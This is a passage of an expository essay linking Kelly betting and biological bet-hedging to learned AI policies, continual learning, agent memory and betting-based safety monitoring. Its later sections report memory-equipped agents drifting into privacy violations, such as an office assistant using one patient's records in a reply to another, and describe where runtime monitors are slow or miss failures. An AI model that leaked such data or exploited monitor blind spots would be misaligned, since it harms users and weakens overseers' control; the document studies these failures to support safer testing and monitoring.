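Here $x$ is the type of year and $c$ is the cue. Kelly had found the same equality for gambling at fair odds. The wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.020 units of information per game, which equals the gambler's growth rate.

Bergstrom and Lachmann show that mutual information is also an upper limit on how much a cue can raise the log growth rate, whatever the payoffs. Suppose a perfect cue has two equally likely values, and one lineage responds to it while another cannot detect it. Half of the uninformed lineage's members make each of the two responses every year. Half of them therefore always make the same response as the informed lineage, so the uninformed lineage's yearly growth factor is at least half as large. The cue can thus at most double the yearly growth factor, raising its logarithm by at most $\ln 2$.

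The actual gain can be smaller than the doubling that the information would allow. With a perfect forecast, the seeds would grow fourfold in good years and wait through bad ones, which gives a long-run factor of 2. This is only 1.73 times the factor without a forecast, because the formula would call for a negative germination share after a forecast of a bad year. That would be like betting against a horse, which a gambler can sometimes do, but the plant can do no better than keep every seed dormant.

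A cue can also carry information without being useful. In the seed example, no seed should germinate if the chance of a good year is below 25%, so a cue that moves this chance between 10% and 20% doesn't affect what the seeds should do. Nemenman (2011), in *Information theory and adaptation*, adds that the benefit of a cue has to outweigh the resources and time needed to get it. Few experiments have tested the equality directly. Nemenman wrote that no experiment had yet shown whether real bacteria reach the limit, and *The Physics of Life* (2025) still describes experiments on the value of information as ones that researchers could do by adapting existing growth chambers.

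### False alarms and misses

When a cue is unreliable, an animal can make two kinds of error. A rabbit that hears a rustle may flee from the wind or stay when there is a fox. Suppose the rabbit always loses 1 unit by fleeing and loses 1,000 by staying if the fox is there. Staying has an expected loss of $1{,}000P$, where $P$ is the probability of a fox, so the rabbit should flee whenever $P$ exceeds 1 in 1,000. If each rustle has a 1-in-500 chance of being a fox, the rabbit should flee every time. It will flee needlessly 499 times for every real fox, but its expected loss will be half what it would be if it stayed.

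The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss named this idea error management in 2000. The physician Randolph Nesse calls a similar argument the smoke detector principle, because people accept alarms set off by burnt toast so that the detector doesn't miss a fire. The average loss is the right measure for the rabbits because foxes catch them separately. If the same missed alarm could kill most of a population at once, the logarithm would give that error even more weight.

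Error management explains why a high rate of false alarms is not necessarily a fault, but it is easy to overuse. Biologists can rarely measure the harm done by both false alarms and missed threats, and if they chose these values afterwards, they could make almost any rate of false alarms look optimal. Frequent fleeing also does not show that an animal overestimates danger, since a rabbit that correctly estimated the danger at 1 in 500 would flee too.

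### When a reliable cue starts to mislead

An ecological trap is a poor habitat that animals prefer because it offers cues that used to indicate a good one. Mayflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects. Dark asphalt reflects similar light, so mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. A poor habitat that animals enter only because better ones are full is not a trap, since they still prefer the better ones.

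In the seed example, the cue was right 75% of the time. Suppose it becomes no better than a coin toss, while half of all years are still good. Plants that still respond to it have a long-run growth factor of exactly 1, so their population stops growing, whereas plants that ignored it would multiply 1.15-fold a year. If the cue is instead right only 25% of the time, the responsive plants' growth factor falls to 0.76 and their population shrinks. Good years are as common as before, so counting good and bad years would not have revealed the problem.

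A population can escape if some members respond less to the cue and their descendants take over before the population dies out. A plant that ignores the cue loses the cue's benefits in normal times but is safe from this kind of change. A hedging strategy can also depend on how often extremes occur. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* (2019) describes how recurring extremes allow strategies to spread even though they do worse in moderate conditions.

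### Desert annuals and bacterial persistence

Desert annuals are the classic evidence for bet-hedging. According to Levien and colleagues, Venable analysed 22 years of data from Arizona and found that species whose success after germination varied more from year to year had lower germination rates. This is what Cohen's model predicts. However, the comparison is between species, which may differ in other ways that affect germination.

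More direct evidence comes from estimating how each species would have done if a different share of its seeds had germinated. In 30 years of records on 12 species of Sonoran Desert winter annuals, delayed germination met the criteria for bet-hedging in every species. Competition between plants also changed the benefit of delaying, so rainfall was only part of the explanation. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019) describes bet-hedging as clearly demonstrated in these plants.

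The explanation does not extend to every annual with dormant seeds. In *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023) studied 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana*, another winter annual whose reproductive success also varies a great deal, and found that bet-hedging could not fully explain their germination rates.

In bacteria, the best-known example is persistence. In the 1940s Bigger treated *Staphylococcus* with penicillin and found that about one cell in a million survived. Unlike resistant bacteria, persisters are genetically the same as the cells that die, but they are dormant or grow very slowly. Balaban and colleagues later filmed *E. coli* in tiny channels, killed most of the cells with ampicillin, and traced the survivors back through the recording. The survivors had become persisters by chance before the drug arrived. This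 is evidence for hedging, because cells that changed only in response to the drug would have been using it as a cue.

The arithmetic also makes hedging plausible. If one cell in a million does not divide, the population loses very little growth. An attack that kills every dividing cell would wipe out a population without persisters, but a population with them can recover its original number in 20 doublings. That takes ten hours if the survivors resume growth at once and double every half hour. Levien and colleagues describe persisters as insurance against a rare catastrophe, and Tal and Tran cite a 2005 study by Kussell and colleagues suggesting that persistence is tuned to how often the environment changes.

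### Selection has no foresight

Kelly's gambler knows the odds and chooses a stake with future games in mind. Natural selection only makes lineages more or less common according to how well they did in past conditions. A plant lineage that germinates 73% of its seeds may become common after centuries with 80% good years, and it will still be common when the climate changes. Calling its trait a bet means that the trait does well under some odds and badly under others, not that anything in the plant forecasts the weather.

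Selection can also take a long time to favour the best strategy. If one lineage germinates 73% of its seeds and another 60%, again with 80% good years, the first grows 1.95-fold a year in the long run and the second 1.90-fold. Starting from the same size, the first is ahead after 30 years only if at most seven of those years were bad, which has a 76% chance. Its chance of being ahead reaches 98% only after about 280 years, and the climate may well change before then.

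Kelly acknowledged that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being rich or broke. Tal and Tran apply this point to biology. They show that the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate eventually overtakes any rival for good, but in one of their simulations this could take more than 500 generations. Before then, large swings in its size could take it below the threshold for extinction. Gamblers face similar swings, and many stake less than Kelly's formula suggests.

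But Tal and Tran also partly defend long-run growth. They model two lineages that share an environment, where each succeeds if it ends up larger or the other dies out first. When each lineage plays its best reply to the other, both use the strategy with the highest long-run growth rate. This holds for any time horizon and for low extinction risks. However, the best reply to a rival that uses another strategy may be different.

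### Growth and survival in finite populations

Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. Maximising the average logarithm of population size avoids favouring growth that almost always ends in extinction, but it doesn't maximise the chance of survival.

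*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates populations in an environment that alternates between good and harsh conditions. Each individual is either fast-growing or hardy, and it inherits the probability that its offspring will be fast-growing. In good conditions, the fast type reproduces five times as quickly as the hardy type. In harsh conditions, neither reproduces, and the fast type dies ten times as quickly. Growth was highest when about 80% of offspring were fast-growing, while extinction risk was lowest when almost none were.

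In populations limited to 100 individuals, evolution settled between these two strategies. Larger populations came closer to the strategy with the highest growth. A harsh period has to last longer to kill off a large population, so extinction becomes less likely as the population grows, while the growth advantage of one strategy over another stays much the same. A second set of conditions, with each type adapted to a different environment, gave the same pattern but needed much larger populations to approach the highest growth. These results come from simulations, and Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues suggest testing the prediction with bacteria.

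Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, found that populations with the same geometric mean can have different chances of survival. They simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and multiplied each generation by one of two equally likely factors:

| Population | Factors | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.75 or 0.80 | 0.775 |
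| Variable | 0.60 or 1.00 | 0.775 |
| Very variable | 0.50 or 1.20 | 0.775 |

All three populations were heading for extinction, but after about 15 generations the very variable one was the most likely to have survivors. A run of good generations can delay its extinction, while the steady population never gets such a run. Reducing variation, the usual purpose of bet-hedging, can therefore make a declining population die out sooner.

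The disagreement was small in another of their comparisons. A population that hedged between good and bad years survived more often than a specialist for the first 30 generations and less often after about 40, but the gap was so small that they needed a million runs to confirm it. In a third example, the best division of offspring between two habitats was close to the one that maximised the geometric mean. Okabe and colleagues still consider the geometric mean a useful guideline. It seems safest for large, growing populations like the one in the seed example.

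In *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) question the usual rule that bet-hedging evolves if and only if it raises geometric mean fitness. Okabe and colleagues cite the published version for the finding that, in populations of about 100, the prediction about which lineage will take over can reverse when the geometric means differ by about 0.01.

The objection in Lande (2007), in *Expected Relative Fitness and the Adaptive Topography of Fluctuating Selection*, applies to large populations too. A population's long-run growth rate is approximately its growth rate in the average environment minus half the variance caused by changing conditions. Lande shows that the expected success of one type *within* a population follows a different formula:

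$$\text{growth rate in the average environment} - \text{covariance with the population's growth rate}.$$

If a type does well when most others do badly, its growth covaries negatively with the population's, which raises its expected success even if its growth varies a lot. Its own long-run growth rate does not reflect this advantage. Lande still finds that evolution is expected to increase the long-run growth rate of the whole population. The proof assumes small or moderate fluctuations and weak selection, so it does not cover plants that leave four seeds one year and none the next. In the single-gene version of the model, random changes in the environment are strong enough to keep the population from reaching the maximum long-run growth rate.

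### Variation that is not a bet

Organisms can vary without hedging. Tal and Tran point out that a mixture of early and late germinators may consist of genetically different plants, each suited to different conditions, instead of one genotype that produces both. Simons (2014) notes that seeds from a single plant may also germinate at different times only because they experience different conditions, with no benefit to the plant. Crowding could also explain delayed germination, since dormant seeds avoid competing with this year's seedlings.

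The same doubt applies to bacteria. Levien and colleagues report that growth rates among genetically identical *E. coli* cells typically vary by only 6% to 18% of the average. This suggests that the variation is an unavoidable by-product of random events inside cells, and that evolution has mostly suppressed it. Among *Salmonella* in infected mice, the figure can reach 60%, and nobody yet knows whether the cells or their surroundings cause the difference.

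To show that such variation is a hedge, biologists need evidence that one genotype produces it, that it lowers average success, and that it raises long-run growth under the conditions the lineage has experienced. For desert annuals, they need decades of records, because a study of a few good years would show only that dormancy reduces reproduction.

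## Learned policies as bets, and testing policies that keep learning

Training favours whatever did well in past conditions, as natural selection does, so a trained policy is a bet in the same loose sense that a plant's trait is. Whether Kelly's mathematics also applies depends on what the training maximises.

### Log loss and the gambler's growth rate

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. This training minimises log loss, which is $-\ln b_x$ if the model gave probability $b_x$ to the token $x$ that came next. Now suppose a gambler divides all the money among the possible tokens in the same proportions, and token $x$ pays $o_x$ per unit staked if it comes next. The money then multiplies by $b_x o_x$, so

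$$\begin{aligned}\ln(b_x o_x) &= \ln o_x - (-\ln b_x)\\ \text{average growth} &= \text{constant} - \text{average log loss.}\end{aligned}$$

The constant depends on the payouts but not on the model, so betting with the model that has the lowest log loss also makes wealth grow fastest. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) notes this equivalence for payouts of 1, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) extends it to any payouts, including ones that change over time.

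If the odds in use differ from those a model has learned, its extra log loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, just as for the seeds. A model that gave zero probability to a token that then appeared would have infinite log loss, so training on log loss discourages ruling any token out. *Deep Gamblers* also lets an image classifier hold back part of its stake when it is unsure, much as the plant keeps some seeds dormant.

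### Rewards, ruin and copies

The account fits less well when training maximises average reward, as reinforcement learning usually does. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes 80% of the time. Log loss is lowest for a model that answers yes with a probability of 80%. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, that model averages 0.68, but a model that always answers yes averages 0.80, so training pushes the model towards always answering yes. If the right answer later becomes no 80% of the time, the model that always answers yes will be right 20% of the time, compared with 32% for the model that sometimes answers no. Some training methods penalise a model for moving far from its original version, which preserves some of its tendency to answer no.

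Maximising the average is still reasonable when rewards add up, as they do for Kelly's gambler who may bet only one dollar a week. But if one failure ends the game, neither the average reward nor the growth rate is much use. Such a failure multiplies the total by zero, which makes the long-run growth rate minus infinity, so a policy that ends the game once in 1,000 uses gets the same score as one that does so once in a billion. The chance of surviving a planned number of uses does distinguish them. Over a million uses, it is practically zero for the first policy and 99.9% for the second.

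Copies of one policy also may not hedge their bets. A plant does so because its seeds respond differently to the same year's conditions. Copies of a policy could do this if they chose their actions at random, but copies that always pick the action with the highest average reward all make the same bet.

For example, suppose 100 trading agents each control 1% of a fund, and each has Kelly's 60% chance of winning an even-money bet. If they are copies that all bet on the same event, the fund can grow by at most 2% a round in the long run, the same as a single gambler. If they bet on 100 independent events, they can stake everything, and the fund grows by nearly 20% a round because the wins and losses largely cancel out.

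### The price of learning the odds

A policy that adapts after deployment revises its bet as results come in. Despons, Peliti and Lacoste (2022), in *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model*, calculate what this costs a gambler who starts without knowing the odds. There are $M$ horses, and the gambler divides all the money among them before each race. After $t$ races, of which horse $x$ has won $n_x$, the share on that horse is

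$$b_x = \frac{n_x+1}{t+M}.$$

The gambler therefore starts with equal bets and moves towards the observed frequencies. The long-run growth rate for fixed bets $b$ is $D(p\,\|\,r) - D(p\,\|\,b)$, where $p$ is the true odds and $r$ is the bookmaker's odds, so the gambler makes money in the long run only if $b$ is closer to $p$ than $r$ is.

Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and that of a comparison strategy. Here the comparison is a gambler who knew the odds from the start, and the average regret grows as

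$$\frac{M-1}{2}\ln t.$$

With two horses, the informed gambler's lead over the learner grows about tenfold between the 100th race and the 10,000th. But the learner's disadvantage per race keeps shrinking, so the learner's growth rate eventually matches the informed gambler's.

At first, the learner usually loses money. Despons and colleagues estimate that the losses last for about $(M-1)/(2D(p\,\|\,r))$ races. With ten horses and a bookmaker whose odds are off by a divergence of 0.01, that is about 450 races. A gambler who can watch without betting should wait that long before starting to bet, but a deployed policy often has to act to learn anything.

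A gambler loses more while learning when each horse's chance of winning depends on the situation. If each result depends on the previous winner, a gambler with ten horses has 90 probabilities to learn instead of nine. If it depends on the last two winners, there are 900. Starting from the bookmaker's odds instead of equal bets reduces the early losses. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make long series of decisions, reports that the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only a fraction of Kelly's amount, to be less sensitive to errors in the estimated odds.

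### Following odds that change

The rule above gives every past race equal weight, so it adjusts slowly if the horses' chances of winning change. If one of two horses wins 80% of the first 1,000 races and 20% of the next 1,000, the gambler will still give it even odds at the end.

A more demanding comparison therefore lets the best choice change. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the standard version. It splits the data into segments, picks the best expert for each segment in hindsight, and adds up their losses. An expert here is any source of predictions. With $m$ switches allowed, the regret is

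$$\sum_t \ell_t \;-\; \min_{\text{at most } m \text{ switches}} \sum_t \ell_{t,\,i_t},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the learner's loss in round $t$ and $i_t$ is the expert chosen for that round. Setting $m=0$ gives the regret against the best fixed choice.

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm keeps this regret small. Each of $N$ experts holds a share $w_i$ of the learner's money. In every round, the learner:

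1. predicts with the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by their shares;
2. multiplies each share by the probability that expert gave to what happened, and rescales the shares to add up to 1;
3. takes a fraction $\alpha$ of every share and divides it equally among all the experts, so that $w_i$ becomes $(1-\alpha)w_i + \alpha/N$.

The third step keeps every expert's share above a minimum. Suppose one expert always gives good years a probability of 80%, and the other gives them 20%. Without sharing, the odds in favour of the first expert would be $4^{60}$ to 1 after a century in which 80 years were good. If good years then became rare, the second expert would need another century to catch up. With $\alpha = 1\%$, its share never falls below 0.5%, and it catches up in about six years.

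If the odds reverse every 100 years for 1,000 years, the better of the two experts has a log loss about 416 higher than someone who always switches at the right time. Fixed share with $\alpha = 1\%$ has a log loss at most 53 higher than that person's.

With a larger $\alpha$, the algorithm follows changes faster but also reacts more to chance. At $\alpha = 50\%$, a single bad year makes the second expert the favourite, even while 80% of years are still good. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the first expert keeps about 97% of the money after one bad year. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out that with $\alpha = 0$ the algorithm never forgets, and with $\alpha = 1$ it returns to the same fixed mixture every round and learns nothing.

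A gambler who estimates the odds from the last $W$ races faces the same trade-off. With two horses, random variation in those results adds about $1/(2W)$ to the log loss per race. Each time the horses' chances of winning switch between 80:20 and 20:80, the outdated results add about $0.26W$ to the total log loss by the time they have all dropped out of the record.

| Races remembered | Extra loss per race, reversal every 1,000 races | Extra loss per race, reversal every 10,000 races |
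|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| 44 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 140 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.131 | 0.014 |

The best memory length is 44 races in one case and about 140 in the other, so choosing how fast to forget is a bet on how often conditions will change.

### Adapting without the right answers

In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts to the inputs it receives during use, without access to the correct answers. Tent, for example, adjusts an image classifier to make its predictions more confident. This is like a gambler who keeps raising the stake on the current favourite without ever learning who won.

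In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million distorted images, ten times as long as the usual test. The distortion gradually changed from one kind to another, as when fog turns to rain.

| Method | Accuracy, shorter stream | Accuracy, long stream of medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
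| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA was one of the best methods on the shorter stream but almost useless on the long one. EATA, which keeps the weights close to their original values, was the only earlier method with trained updates that stayed more accurate than the unadapted network on the long stream. When Press and colleagues used a vision transformer, however, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

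RDumb runs ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. ETA reaches its best accuracy within about 200 steps and then declines slowly, so it recovers quickly after a reset. In a separate tuning test, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps, and 46.4% with resets every 2,000 steps. Resetting would work less well if ETA took much longer to relearn the new conditions.

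Later work has found another way to limit the damage, but resetting still does well. Many methods train the network to agree with a "teacher", a running average of its own past weights. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that this only delays the decline. At the usual setting, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher has picked up the network's mistakes, and training the network to agree with it reinforces them.

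Sójka and colleagues tried a frozen teacher, one that never changes. On long streams, four methods with averaged teachers ended at least one point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 tests. With a frozen teacher, this happened in three. But freezing the teacher also lowered one method's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on a stream that repeated the same images 20 times. A slowly changing teacher did better than a frozen one over 20 repetitions, but much worse over 100. With batches of 64 images, RDumb still had the best average accuracy of all the methods, at 53.3%.

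### Language-model agents that remember

Language-model agents can learn while in use without changing their weights, by keeping notes or records of earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether this helps by running each agent twice on the same tasks, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every task. The gain is the difference in reward between the two runs, as a share of the improvement that was possible.

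The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in view. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 20.2% with Mem0, a system that retrieves selected memories. Two systems that had the model write and revise its own notes gave gains of only about 8%. Some agents also failed to correct early mistakes or update outdated beliefs, for example after the layout of a database changed halfway through.

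An agent that repeatedly rewrites its notes can perform worse than it would with none. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, revising the lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the problem was the repeated rewriting.

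Stronger agents that managed their own memory also improved and then declined over 400 steps:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still performed better with its memory than without it. Keeping the raw records, as in the experiments with full histories, avoids much of the damage, but the records eventually become too long to use.

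Other results are more encouraging. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights learned from the ordinary feedback they received at work, and that what one model had stored also helped other models. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated a model's weights during use and replayed past experience to it. On an adversarial task, what the model learned carried over better to later situations than when the experience was kept in the prompt, and the model forgot less.

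The best method seems to depend on how the world changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small language model. A method that rewrites the prompt raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all the gain after the tasks switched to biology. Training the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions preserved old skills better but was slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning updated facts best but was sensitive to noisy rewards. These are versions of the tradeoff that $\alpha$ controls in the fixed-share algorithm.

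A high score on a series of tasks does not show how much an agent learned. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gives agents linked professional assignments, the best agent passed 47.7% of levels. According to the paper, isolating the benefit of knowledge carried between tasks would require a matched run with the memory reset before each task. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) includes a no-memory comparison on four energy-related research tasks and finds that relevant memories had a near-zero benefit for both Opus and GPT-5.6-Sol.

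### Testing a policy that keeps changing

If a policy learns after its test, the result describes a version that may no longer exist. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure on Monday give a 95% upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate of Monday's version, but that bound doesn't apply to a version that has kept learning until Friday.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how harmless experience can make an agent less safe. One of their examples is an office assistant that uses one patient's medical records in a reply to another. They saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each saved version the same 40 requests, without letting it learn from them. They also gave the requests to the agent with no memory.

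The share of requests on which memory caused a violation generally rose with experience. It reached 30% to 50% for several designs that search widely through old records, but often stayed at 10% to 20% for a design that keeps only recent records. The requests came from a set that had already caused violations in a pilot, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

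Fixed requests matter because the inputs change along with the agent's memory. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an agent on real Enron emails from the period before the company collapsed, violations accumulated even without memory. Anyone who judged the memory by counting violations over time would have blamed it for violations caused by changes in the emails.

Regular retesting can still miss a sudden change. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. A trend fitted to the first 50 rounds would not have predicted this.

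A developer can avoid some of this by freezing each new version and testing it before release. If the policy resets periodically, a tester can instead run it through whole cycles from one reset to the next. If 3,000 independent cycles contain no failure, at most about one cycle in 1,000 fails, including failures that adaptation causes within a cycle. This assumes that the test inputs resemble those in use. It also requires a lot of data, since 3,000 cycles with RDumb's settings would take 192 million images.

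### Monitoring by betting

A developer can also watch for failures while a policy is in use, but repeating an ordinary statistical test is a poor way to do this. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on new data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Betting avoids this problem. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. After each episode, with $z=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, it multiplies the stake by

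$$1+\lambda(z-\varepsilon),$$

where $\lambda$, the size of the bet, is fixed before the episode and lies between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proves that the stake cannot be expected to grow if the claim is true. For example, with a limit of one in 1,000 and $\lambda = 9$, a failure multiplies the stake by almost ten and a success reduces it by 0.9%. At a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000, these effects cancel out on average.

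The monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the claim is true, the chance of this *ever* happening is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, someone could start with 1, stop on reaching 20, and expect to end with more than 1, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. This result is Ville's inequality, and *WATCH* (2025) uses it to monitor AI systems after deployment. The episodes need not be independent, and the policy may keep learning between them, as long as the claim holds for each episode given everything that came before.

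Detecting very rare failures is slow, however. If the monitor knows the true failure rate and sizes its bets accordingly, its stake grows at Kelly's rate, which is the divergence between the true rate and the limit. The average number of episodes before an alarm is then roughly:

| Limit | True rate twice the limit | True rate ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,400 | 280 |
| 1 in a million | 8.4 million | 280,000 |

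About 17 failures happen before the alarm when the true rate is twice the limit, and about three when it is ten times the limit, so this alarm comes too late if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

In practice, the true rate is unknown. If the bets are sized for a tenfold increase but the rate has only doubled, the stake tends to shrink, and the monitor may never raise the alarm. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore divides the money among several betting strategies. With four equal accounts, the best one has to reach 80 on its own, which takes about 46% longer than reaching 20.

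A long good record also makes the monitor slower to react. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million episodes and the monitor sizes its bets for twice that rate. After ten million episodes without a failure, it has only 0.00005 of its starting stake left. If the failure rate then rises to twice the limit, an alarm takes about 34 million more episodes, compared with 8.4 million from a full stake. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* limits this delay by keeping some money in reserve to start new accounts later, much as fixed share keeps some weight on experts that have been losing.

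The formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, so a monitor can also bet on more common warning signs, such as hard braking. If the limit is one hard-braking event in 1,000 trips, the monitor would detect a doubling of that rate after about 8,400 trips. But it would miss a rise in crashes if the policy did not also brake hard more often.
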